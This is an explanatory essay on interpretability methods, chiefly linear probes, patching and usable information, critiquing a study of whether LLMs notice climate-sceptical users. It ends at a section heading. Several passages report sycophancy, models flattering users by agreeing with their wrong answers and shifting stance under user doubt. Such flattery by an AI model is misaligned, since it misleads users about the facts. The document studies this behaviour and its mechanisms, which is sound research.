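# Robust behaviour without a linearly decodable signal: did the model understand the signal or fail to perceive it?

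## What does it mean for a model to represent a signal and to behave robustly?

A language model's answer can change with how a user asks a question, even when the facts stay the same. Researchers therefore test whether the answer holds when they change one feature of the prompt, called the *signal*, such as a user's doubt about climate science or the frustration in a speaker's voice. They also examine the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, often with a simple classifier called a linear probe. The two kinds of result are hard to interpret together when the answer stays the same and the probe doesn't find the signal.

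Suppose a user writes that global warming looks overblown, and then asks what has caused the warming since 1950. Two models both reply that human activity is the main cause, as firmly as they would to a user who voiced no doubt. One model registered the doubt and, if asked, can correctly say what this user believes. The other cannot tell this user from a neutral one. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) studied three open-weight models and called robustness active where a model recognises the scepticism and accidental where it does not. Its main evidence for accidental robustness was a probe that did much worse on one model than on the other two. How much such a probe can establish depends on what it measures, and on what one means by *represent* and *robust*.

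### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's list by mixing in information from the tokens before it. The model uses the final token's list from the last layer to compute the probabilities of the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in Cheon's study, has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28.

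A *hidden state* is the list of numbers at one layer for one token position. It is a vector, written h, with a few thousand entries in models of this size. A prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,600 hidden states in a model with 32 layers, and a researcher has to decide which to examine. Information about a user's doubt might be in the hidden states at the words that express the doubt, at the last token before the answer begins, or at both.

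### How a linear probe works

Nobody can read a user's attitude off a few thousand numbers by eye. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed training a second, very simple classifier to do the reading. They worked with image-recognition networks and compared their probes to thermometers, since a probe takes a measurement at one place and leaves the network as it was. For a signal that is either present or absent, the probe computes

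p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the signal is present.

For example, let the hidden state h have only two entries, with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. For h = (2, −1), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82 and the probe predicts "present". For h = (0, −1), the total is −1.5, so p is about 0.18 and the probe predicts "absent". The prediction changes where the total crosses zero. These points form a straight line, or a flat surface when h has more entries. The probe is linear in the sense that it can only divide the space of hidden states in two along one such flat boundary.

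To build a probe for scepticism, a researcher writes the same questions with and without a sceptical remark, runs the model on all of them, and saves the hidden states from a chosen layer and position with their labels. An optimiser then adjusts w and b, but not the model's own weights, to make p high for the sceptical prompts and low for the neutral ones. Alain and Bengio point out that this fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. A poor score is therefore rarely due to an unlucky training run, though it can easily be due to too few examples.

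With thousands of weights and perhaps a hundred prompts, a probe can fit its training examples perfectly even when the labels are random. It should therefore be judged only by its accuracy on held-out examples, which are not used in training. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to train the probe on one dataset and evaluate it on another. When data are scarce, researchers cross-validate by dividing the examples into, say, five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) used a neutral and a frustrated recording of every question and kept both in the same part, so that the probe was never tested on a question it had been trained on.

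A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. If half the test prompts are sceptical, guessing scores 0.5 on average, which is the chance level in Cheon's study. If 80% are neutral, a probe that always answers "neutral" scores 0.8 without detecting anything. Guessing can also beat chance by luck. On 50 balanced test prompts, it gets 30 or more right about one time in ten. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews another baseline, a probe trained on the same network with its weights randomised. Such probes can be surprisingly accurate. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

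The linear representation hypothesis would explain why a tool as simple as a linear probe can work. It holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states, a wording that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces to Elhage and colleagues. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises this by treating a hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Under this hypothesis, a probe can detect a concept by measuring how far the hidden state extends in that concept's direction.

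Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version has known exceptions (some models arrange the days of the week in a circle), and the weak version does not imply that scepticism in particular is represented linearly. The survey recommends limiting each claim of linear representation to one model, one location inside it, one feature and one set of inputs. The same limits apply to a failed probe, meaning one that scores at chance or well below what researchers take to show a clear representation.

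### Four claims inside the word "represents"

Cheon's claim that a model does not linearly represent scepticism rests on a probe score. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) sets out a much more demanding set of conditions for representation: an internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman holds that these conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. Four claims fall between Cheon's usage and Yetman's, and they need different evidence.

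The weakest is that the hidden states *encode* the signal, which means that they vary systematically with it in some form. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define encoding by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the signal. In their smallest example, M is a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the hidden state contains only M². The state carries a great deal of information about M, since a value of 9 narrows M down to 3 or −3. But no readout, however complex, can recover the sign, so the best estimate of M, measured by squared error, is always zero, the same as it would be without the hidden state.

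A signal is *linearly decodable* when a linear probe predicts it above chance on held-out examples. This depends on the form of the information as well as its presence. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout contains the same information, but only the photograph lets a person recognise the lion in time to escape. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows Pythia-6.9B through its training on sentences whose verb must agree with the subject. Early on, a probe can already distinguish singular from plural subjects, but the model's output does not yet favour the correct verb. The probe learns its direction from the labels, whereas the model's output stage uses the difference between its current weights for the two verb forms, which does not yet point in a direction that favours the correct verb.

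A model *perceives* a signal when it can itself tell whether the signal is present, as shown by a task whose answer depends on it. Luo and colleagues gave eight audio models such a task, asking them to label a speaker's tone as neutral or frustrated. The models answered "frustrated" for 40–75% of the recordings in which only the words were frustrated, but for at most 3.1% of those in which only the voice was. By this test the models did not perceive the frustrated voice, although linear probes could distinguish it from the neutral voice inside the two models open to inspection, with accuracies of 0.67 and 0.69 where guessing gives 0.5.

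The same gap exists in text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether Llama 3.1 8B can identify which capabilities a query calls for. It compares probes on the model with the model's own answers after four worked examples. In 29.6% of queries, the probes got all three labels right and the model's answer did not; the reverse happened in 3.6%. But a model can fail a labelling task even if it perceives the signal. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the wording of the question and the choice of labels. Success at such a task is therefore better evidence that a model perceives the signal than failure is that it doesn't.

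*Perceive* is an operational term here and implies nothing about experience. Yetman likewise stresses that a system's representations need not be conscious or open to introspection. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This finding is about encoding and leaves open whether the model feels anything.

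Finally, a model *uses* a signal when changing the encoded signal inside the model changes the model's behaviour. Su and Zhang imagine a model whose hidden state consists of two independent numbers, M and Z, and whose output is the sign of Z. A probe reads M without error, but changing M has no effect on the output, while flipping the sign of Z reverses it, so the model uses Z and not M. Real networks contain both used and unused information, and so do brains. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, though only some of that activity predicted how people sorted the objects. Belinkov explains that a probe's accuracy cannot show what the model does with the information, because researchers train the probe separately from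 the model.

The hidden states must encode a signal for a probe to decode it or for the model to perceive it, but neither of these implies the other. The frustrated voice was decodable but not perceived, and a model could also perceive a signal through a code that no linear probe can read. Whether a model uses a signal also depends on the task. A model that correctly reports a user's scepticism has used the scepticism to produce that report, but may not use it when explaining what warmed the planet.

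### Two meanings of robust behaviour

In one common sense, a system behaves robustly when it keeps succeeding under changed conditions at a task that requires the signal. A well-known example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. According to Yetman, up to 99.99% of its moves were legal, and the figure was still 99.98% after they retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree. Because the legality of a move depends on where the pieces stand, it would be hard to succeed so often in unfamiliar positions without information about the board.

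If X influences Z only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does (the data processing inequality). A model computes its output from the hidden states of any given layer, taken over all token positions, so those states must encode at least as much about the board as the output reveals. Yet linear probes trained to separate black pieces from white ones in Othello-GPT reached only 62–75% accuracy. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy rose to 99% when Nanda and colleagues trained probes to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces. The information was already in the hidden states, but the black and white labels did not match how the model encoded it.

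It may also turn out that the task never required the signal. Yetman imagines a driver without a map who reaches an unfamiliar school by habitually taking every right turn, which happens to lead there. A model can perform well through a similar shortcut, in which case the probe's negative result is correct.

In tests with sceptical or frustrated users, *robust* usually means *invariant*, so that behaviour stays the same, within a stated margin, whether or not the signal is present. Luo and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on frustrated and neutral versions of the same questions, and count the behaviour as changed only if the difference exceeds 5 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. A model can pass this test without detecting frustration. Similarly, a printed encyclopaedia would pass a test with climate sceptics, because it gives every reader the same account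 of climate change.

The theorem that made Othello-GPT puzzling does not help with invariance, because an output that never varies with the signal carries no information about it, whether the hidden states carry a lot of information or none. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) proposes the ratio η = I(V;Y)/I(V;H), the information that the output Y carries about a fact V divided by the information that the hidden state H carries about it. If V is the user's scepticism and the model is fully invariant to it, the numerator is zero. If the hidden states encode the scepticism, η is zero, and the model had information that its answer did not reflect. If they do not encode it, the ratio is 0/0, and there was nothing for the answer to reflect. An observer who sees only the answers cannot distinguish these cases.

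A probe for the user's scepticism can score low for several reasons. The model may never have encoded the scepticism, in which case its steadiness is *accidental robustness*, invariance that exists only because the model does not perceive the signal. Or the model may have encoded the scepticism and the probe missed it, because the encoding was not linear, the researcher probed the wrong layer or token, or the sample was too small. The model might then perceive the user's doubt without giving way to it, which is *active robustness*. It might also encode the doubt without perceiving it, as seems to have happened with the frustrated voice.

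## What did the study of science scepticism find?

Cheon's study, published in July 2026, addressed a concern about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of the facts. When a user doubts settled science, a model might present the consensus as one view among several. None of the three models did this on the climate questions. Two changed their answers in other ways, and the third, Mistral-7B, hardly changed its answers at all. Cheon concluded that Mistral's answers stayed steady because it failed to perceive the user's doubt.

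### The questions and the measures

Cheon asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B about climate change, vaccines and evolution. Each question had four signal levels. The user is neutral at S0, expresses concern at S1, and expresses scepticism at S2 and more strongly at S3. Concern is a control because it also reveals a personal attitude. If the answers shifted as much after concern as after scepticism, the cause would be the user expressing any attitude, not doubt about the science.

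The single-turn part of the study, in which the user writes one message and the model replies once, produced 135,000 responses. Cheon first used a judge that graded answers on a scale, but the scale was too coarse, and many answers already had the top grade, so their scores could not rise. Cheon therefore relied on lexical markers, which are words and phrases that indicate whether an answer asserts the consensus, hedges or gives false balance. These markers can reveal smaller shifts, but an answer can mention scientific agreement more often without taking a firmer position.

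To check for this, Cheon had pairs of answers judged side by side. The answer given to the sceptic was judged firmer in 63.6% of pairs (p = .007), compared with 50% expected by chance. The shift is therefore partly in stance, not just style, but it is modest, since more than a third of the pairs did not show it.

### What changed in the answers and in the probes

The table gives the change in each model's consensus-assertion score on climate questions under scepticism, next to the results of Cheon's linear probes.

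| Model | Change in consensus assertion | Best probe accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Layers with 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.119 | 100% | 0.929–1.000 | 14 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.054 | 100% | 0.929–1.000 | 12 of 28 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.002 | 72% | 0.583–0.825 | 0 of 32 |

Llama reacted against sceptical users by asserting the consensus more strongly, which Cheon calls reactive assertion. Qwen softened its tone but kept its position (surface hedging), and Mistral did neither (non-response). In a further analysis, Llama's reaction was attributed to consensus assertion, which rose by 0.042 for each step up in scepticism, and not to a change in false balance. The p-value was below 10⁻⁷⁷, but the effect size is a better guide because, with so many responses, even a small effect produces a tiny p-value.

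Mistral might have looked unresponsive because its neutral answers already asserted the consensus as strongly as the markers could measure. Cheon found almost no correlation between a model's neutral score and its later change (r = 0.10, p = .70). This counts against a ceiling effect as the general explanation, but a correlation across all the models can't rule one out for Mistral.

The linear probes classified prompts as neutral or strongly sceptical, using 50 examples per model and five-fold cross-validation at every layer. They made no errors at many layers of Llama and Qwen. On Mistral, the best probe was at the sixteenth layer and classified 36 of the 50 examples correctly.

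Cheon also tried a nonlinear probe on Mistral, a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel (RBF-SVM). This classifier compares a new hidden state x with each training example y by computing

K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

The result is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate that depends on γ. Because the classifier works with distances, its boundary can curve. If the neutral prompts formed a cluster and the sceptical prompts a ring around it, an RBF-SVM could separate them but a linear probe could not. The RBF-SVM scored 46% on Mistral.

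### The patching experiment

A probe only reads hidden states, so Cheon used activation patching to look for evidence that the models use what the probes found. It copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model answers a sceptic more firmly than a neutral user. A researcher can run it on the sceptical prompt, replace the hidden states at one layer with those from the neutral prompt, and let the model finish. If the model then answers as it would a neutral user, the replaced states carried the influence of the scepticism.

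Cheon reports 50% recovery from patching across all items and 83% on those where the answers originally diverged. The statistical test gave p = .39, so the overall result could easily be due to chance. On many items the judge gave both answers the top grade, so patching had no difference to undo. Cheon also did not establish a clean positive control, a case where the signal is known to matter and patching can be shown to detect it. Without one, a null result may mean that the hidden states do not carry the influence or that the test is too weak to find it. Cheon therefore makes no decisive causal claim and bases the account of the mechanism on the probes.

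Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, ran a patching experiment that avoids both problems. They asked multiple-choice science questions, once plainly and once with a user who names a wrong answer, and kept only the questions on which the model switched to the user's answer. Every item then had a difference to undo. They measured recovery with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. If Δ is the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the user's wrong answer, then

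recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

For example, if Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 after the user's opinion and 1 after patching, recovery is 3/6, or 50%.

They also patched into a run with no stated opinion, in which they had swapped the letters of two answer options to change the correct letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching had almost no effect on this run before layer 17 and a large effect from layer 17 on. When the user stated an opinion, recovery began earlier, at around layer 12. The run with swapped letters shows that the method can detect a change with a known cause. The earlier recovery shows that the user's opinion reaches the last token before the model retrieves its answer. Cheon's patching has no comparable reference point, so it cannot confirm that Llama or Qwen uses the scepticism that the probes decoded.

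### From a weak probe to accidental robustness

Cheon's conclusion about Mistral combines the behaviour with the probes:

1. Under scepticism, Llama and Qwen change how they answer, and Mistral does not.
2. A linear probe separates sceptical from neutral prompts perfectly in Llama and Qwen but reaches only 72% in Mistral, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.
3. Mistral therefore does not linearly represent the scepticism "at all", and the 46% from the RBF-SVM gives no sign of a nonlinear representation either.
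4. A model cannot resist a signal that it does not represent, so Mistral's steadiness is not resistance.
5. Mistral's robustness is accidental. Qwen represents the scepticism and holds its position, and Llama represents it and counters it, so their robustness is active.

Cheon expects accidental robustness to fail under longer pressure or on other topics, and reports that Mistral does start to react there.

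It is hard to conclude from a probe score of 72% that a model has no representation at all. Cheon also moves from "does not represent" to "fails to perceive", although the study used behavioural measures, probes and patching, none of which involved asking a model what the user believes.

### Is 72% the same as nothing?

Random guessing would get 36 or more of 50 examples right about 13 times in 10,000 (p = .0013). So by Cheon's own test, scepticism is linearly decodable in Mistral, though much less cleanly than in the other two models. The claim that Mistral does not linearly represent scepticism at all is too strong.

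However, the p-value is too small because Cheon trained a probe at each of 32 layers and reported the best. If the layers were independent, guessing would reach 36 out of 50 on at least one of them about 4% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the true figure is probably lower.

Choosing the best layer also inflates the accuracy. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured this inflation in models of electrical brain recordings in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. The best test score at any layer exceeded the test score of a layer chosen on separate data by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the most extreme of 36 cases. The effect can be much smaller in language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports an inflation of 0.001 to 0.019 for probes at 12 layers. Cheon's Mistral scores each have a standard error of about six percentage points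 because they are based on 50 examples, so luck could inflate the best of them by more than it did in that study.

The binomial test behind the p-value also assumes that the 50 predictions are independent, like coin tosses, but in cross-validation the probes share most of their training examples. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, which describes software for decoding brain images, says that cross-validated accuracies do not follow a binomial distribution and warns against using binomial tests on them. Cheon's confidence intervals depend on the same assumption. A permutation test avoids it. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, repeats the entire procedure after each shuffle, and counts how often the shuffled data score at least as well as the real data. If each repetition also picks its best layer, the test corrects for that choice too.

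All of this makes Mistral's 72% less secure and closer to chance, which strengthens Cheon's case. It hardly affects the results for Llama and Qwen, whose probes were perfect at a dozen or more layers. The firmest probing result is therefore that a linear probe finds the scepticism far less easily in Mistral than in Llama or Qwen. Mistral may still encode it faintly, or in a form or place that the probe missed.

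The RBF-SVM tested for a nonlinear form of the signal and scored 46%, about what guessing gives. Hsu, Chang and Lin (2003), in *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*, explain why such a score may reflect the classifier's settings. An RBF-SVM can imitate a linear one, so it should do at least as well, but only after a search for good values of γ and of C, the penalty for errors on the training examples. On one biological dataset, accuracy rose from 57% with default settings to 79% after rescaling the inputs, and to 85% after the search.

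Another of their examples, with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 measurements for each, resembles Cheon's problem in having few cases and thousands of numbers per case. A linear SVM scored 99% and the tuned RBF-SVM scored 97%, with a best γ of about 0.00003. If γ is far too large, K is close to zero for every pair of different examples, so it gives the classifier no useful information about which examples are similar.

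A linear probe scored 72% on Mistral's hidden states, so a well-tuned RBF-SVM should score close to that on the same states. It scored only 46%, which suggests poor settings or too few examples, unless the linear probe's score was luck. At least one of the two scores is therefore an unreliable measure of the information in those states.

Cheon does not report which token position the probes read, which affects how to interpret every score. A probe on the last token before the answer would miss any sign of the user's scepticism that Mistral represented only at the sceptical words. Models also wrap a user's message in different formatting tokens, so the last token may not play the same role in all three. If the probes read an average over the whole prompt, that average included the sceptical words, and the perfect scores for Llama and Qwen could reflect vocabulary more than the user's attitude.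 Comparing scepticism with concern would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the reported probe scores compare scepticism only with neutral prompts.

### The comparison with Llama and Qwen

Cheon argues that behavioural tests cannot distinguish resisting a signal from failing to notice it. This holds for models whose answers stay the same, but Llama's answers change. Llama does not give way to the sceptic, yet it reacts the most of the three models. Qwen comes closer to invariance, though its consensus assertion still rises by 0.054 and its tone softens.

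On the climate questions, Mistral's behaviour alone therefore distinguishes it from Llama and Qwen. The study has no clear case of a model with a perfect probe score and an unchanging answer to compare with Mistral. The probe adds little for Llama and Qwen, because answers that vary with the scepticism must come from hidden states that vary with it. It could add most for Mistral, whose steady answers are consistent with either understanding the signal or failing to perceive it, but its result for Mistral is ambiguous.

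Three models are also too few to link a weak probe score to unresponsive behaviour. Even if the two were unrelated, the model with the lowest probe score would be the least responsive one time in three. Llama and Qwen respond quite differently even though both have perfect probe scores.

### Mistral and other signals from users

Other experiments have found related signals in the hidden states of Mistral-7B models. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 maths and science problems in six emotional tones without changing the quantities or the question. They trained linear probes on final-layer hidden states averaged over all tokens. In Mistral-7B, the probes identified each emotion with at least 99.1% accuracy, about as well as in Llama and Qwen. The emotional wording also lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56% to 49.5%.

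Linear probes can thus work very well on Mistral's hidden states, so the 72% needs an explanation specific to Cheon's signal, token position or sample. The amount of text that changes may be the reason. Dokme and colleagues altered the wording throughout each problem, which gives a probe more differences to detect than a sceptical remark added to an otherwise identical question.

Chen and colleagues studied opinions that are closer to scepticism. They examined the attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the components that move information between tokens. In cases where the model had followed a user's wrong answer, they replaced the output of ten heads at the last token with the same heads' output from the run without an opinion. The share of answers that followed the user fell from 100% to 18.6%, so this model encodes a user's stated opinion and uses it.

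Mistral also responds to doubt when the user doesn't propose another answer. When the user rejected a correct answer and asked whether the model was sure, Mistral changed 10.7% of the answers it could otherwise give reliably, compared with 38.6% for Llama. This doubt is a more direct challenge than a passing remark about climate science, so Mistral may detect it without detecting the remark. But Mistral's steadiness in Cheon's study is unlikely to be due to a general inability to detect users' doubts.

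## Does a failed linear probe show that the signal is missing?

Cheon took a linear probe's weak performance as evidence that Mistral-7B does not represent a user's scepticism. Even if the probe had scored exactly at chance at every layer, with thousands of prompts and the right token position, the hidden states could still carry the scepticism. For a model that takes text as input, a theorem from 2025 makes it almost certain that they do, so the open question is whether the rest of the model can use this information.

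### Different prompts give different hidden states

Llama, Qwen and Mistral are all transformers. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a standard text transformer gives different hidden states at the last token for any two different prompts. The proof assumes that the weights start at random values and then go through any finite number of training steps. The result holds even though several steps inside a transformer look as if they should lose information. Normalisation, for instance, rescales every hidden state to a standard size, so two states that differ only in size become the same.

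The proof starts with two prompts, s and s′, and treats the distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights θ:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here r(s; θ) is the last token's final hidden state. Every component of the model is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point, so D is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

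Nikolaou and colleagues rule out that D is zero everywhere by constructing weights for which it is above zero. If the prompts differ at the last token, that token's embedding is enough to separate them. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Randomly initialized weights therefore have zero probability of making D exactly zero. Training preserves this, because a gradient descent step cannot map a set of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

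The experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about five billion in total, and found no two prompts with the same last-token state in any model they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at one layer. At each position in order, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose hidden state matches the given state. On 50 prompts of ten tokens each, it recovered every token from both models.

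The last-token state identifies the exact prompt, including any sceptical remark, so it contains complete information about whether the user is sceptical. Su and Zhang measure encoding by mutual information, and by that measure Mistral encodes the user's doubt as fully as Llama and Qwen do. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails.

However, the theorem also holds for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about the climate or people, so complete information in this sense requires no understanding. The theorem also guarantees only that two states differ, not that they differ enough to matter. At the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states among the 100,000 prompts were 0.001 apart. Later layers might treat two such states as the same.

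Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, breaks the smoothness that the proof depends on. This seems to matter little in practice, since Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical states in quantised models either. They leave multimodal models as an open problem, which is a more important limit for the speech experiments. The theorem therefore does not establish that a frustrated tone of voice survives when an audio model converts sound into vectors.

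For text, then, accidental robustness must mean that the hidden states contain information about the signal in a form the rest of the model cannot use.

### Information that a reader can use

An army that intercepts an encrypted message holds a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, in the sense of mutual information, and can do nothing with it. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on the reader. They describe the reader by a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that this reader is able to apply. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) writes the usable information that X provides about Y as

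I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the average error of the best rule in V that predicts Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the average error of the best rule in V that sees X. The error on one example is −log₂ of the probability that the rule gave to the correct answer, so it is measured in bits.

Let X be a hidden state, Y whether the user is sceptical, and V the set of linear probes. If half the users are sceptical, the best prediction without X is a probability of 0.5 every time, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. A probe that assigns probability 0.9 to the correct label on every prompt has a log loss of 0.15 bits. If no linear probe does better, the usable information is 0.85 bits. If no linear probe improves on 0.5, the usable information is zero, even though the mutual information between X and Y may be a full bit. When V contains every possible function, usable information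 equals mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about highly nonlinear codes, which can have high total information but low usable information.

Processing a state cannot increase its mutual information with the signal, but it can increase the usable information, as Xu and colleagues point out. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no information but makes the message readable. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives an example from language processing, where a classifier learns more easily from embeddings (vectors that a trained network has computed from the text) than from raw counts of short word sequences. Similarly, a linear probe may fail at one layer of a model and succeed at the next because the next layer has rearranged information that was already there.

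To tell active from accidental robustness, we need to know whether the model's later layers, with their actual weights, can use the signal. A linear probe is only a rough test of this. The later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that the probe misses. They may also fail to use information that the probe finds, as apparently happened in the audio models with the frustrated voice.

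### What behaviour reveals about the hidden states

Behaviour gives more direct evidence about what the rest of the model can use. For a signal, the data processing inequality from the Othello-GPT example becomes

I(signal; output) ≤ I(signal; hidden states)

Suppose half the users are sceptical, and a model firmly asserts the scientific consensus to 80% of the sceptics but only 40% of the neutral users. Whether the answer is firm then gives 0.12 bits of information about whether the user is sceptical, so the hidden states at every layer must carry at least that much. If a linear probe scored at chance on those states, the signal would still be there, either encoded nonlinearly or somewhere the probe was not applied.

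If the model is firm with 60% of both groups, the left-hand side is zero, so invariance proves nothing either way.

For text models, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues shows that the hidden states carry the information, but not that the later layers can use it. Behaviour that varies with the signal shows that they can. Llama's firmer replies to sceptics are evidence of this kind. Mistral's steady answers on climate do not show whether its later layers can use the scepticism.

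### Four remarks that no straight line can separate

A neural network can easily use some encodings that a linear probe cannot decode. For example, a hidden state might have two entries. The first, x₁, is +1 if the user doubts a claim and −1 if the user is sure of it. The second, x₂, is +1 if the claim agrees with climate science and −1 if it contradicts the science.

| The user … | x₁ | x₂ | Sceptical of the science? |
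|---|---|---|---|
| doubts that humans are warming the planet | +1 | +1 | yes |
| is sure that global warming is a hoax | −1 | −1 | yes |
| doubts that global warming is a hoax | +1 | −1 | no |
| is sure that humans are warming the planet | −1 | +1 | no |

The two entries determine the right answer completely, since the user is sceptical exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal. A linear probe would need a positive total for both sceptics:

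w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

Adding these gives 2b > 0, so b must be positive. It would also need a negative total for the other two users:

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding these gives 2b < 0, so b must be negative. No choice of weights meets all four conditions. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR). On a graph, the two sceptics are at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two users.

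A network needs only two neurons to solve the problem. One computes x₁ + x₂, the other computes −x₁ − x₂, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Their outputs add up to 2 for both sceptics and 0 for the other two users, so a linear probe on this sum would make no errors. A model could represent what a user doubts and which claims are true, and combine the two only when a task requires it, in which case a linear probe applied before that step would fail.

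Cheon's prompts compare users who express scepticism with users who express no attitude, so a probe could score well by detecting only that the user had expressed doubt, without solving an XOR problem. XOR is a better model for a test in which the neutral users also express doubts, but about something else.

### When the average hidden state does not move

The two sceptics in the example have an average state of (0, 0), and so do the other two users, which is why a linear probe fails here. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) showed that a linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state differs with and without the signal.

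Training a probe means minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The usual losses are convex functions of the probe's total z = w·h + b, which means that their graphs never bend downwards. For any convex function, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average. Let both groups have the same average hidden state μ. Then each group's average total is w·μ + b, and

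average loss within a group ≥ loss at w·μ + b

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that ignores the hidden state and always outputs w·μ + b. So for every linear probe, there is a constant guess that does at least as well. But if the averages differ, a probe that measures how far each state lies along the difference has an advantage over a constant guess, though the advantage may be too small to detect with 50 examples.

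Belrose and colleagues use the result to delete a signal. Their method makes the group averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible, after which no linear classifier can detect the signal. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), deleting a yes-or-no signal this way removes at most one of the thousands of directions in a large model.

A linear probe that fails even with unlimited data therefore shows that the sceptical remark doesn't change the average hidden state. The remark could still move individual states a long way. For example, it might push the states for climate questions in one direction and those for vaccine questions in the opposite direction, so that the movements cancel. A probe trained on both topics together would then fail, but a separate probe for each topic could succeed.

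The theorem concerns average loss, and other ways of scoring a probe can give different results. Accuracy can exceed 50% even when no linear probe beats a constant guess on average loss. In the XOR example, a line that cuts off one corner of the square classifies three of the four users correctly, although the averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a similar warning about AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the signal above a random one without it.

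### At the last layer, the probe partly repeats the behaviour

Equal averages have a further consequence at the end of the network. To predict the next token, the model normalises the last token's final hidden state, giving a vector n, and multiplies it by a matrix W:

logits = W n

Some models also add a constant, which makes no difference here. Because this step is linear, the average logits for sceptical users are W times their average n, and the same holds for neutral users. If the two averages of n are equal, every token has the same average logit in both conditions. So if a linear probe on n fails completely, the scepticism does not change any token's average logit, which is already a form of invariance.

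The reverse is usually true as well. In Mistral-7B, W has about 32,000 rows, one for each token, and only 4,096 columns. If the columns are linearly independent, as expected for a matrix of this shape, equal average logits require equal averages of n. The average logits then stay the same exactly when no linear probe here beats a constant guess, so neither fact can explain the other. This result could occur whether the model recognised the user's doubt in its middle layers and then set it aside, or never recognised it.

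The overlap is only partial because behavioural tests do not measure average logits. Scepticism might raise a token's logit on half the questions and lower it on the rest, which changes individual answers but not the average. It might also change the logits of tokens that don't affect how firmly the answer asserts the consensus. In that case, a probe at the last layer could succeed even though the measured behaviour stays the same.

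None of this applies to the middle layers, because a model does not compute its logits directly from them. Cheon's best probe on Mistral was at the sixteenth of 32 layers, so its result is more independent of the behaviour than a last-layer result would be.

### A network that uses a code linear probes cannot read

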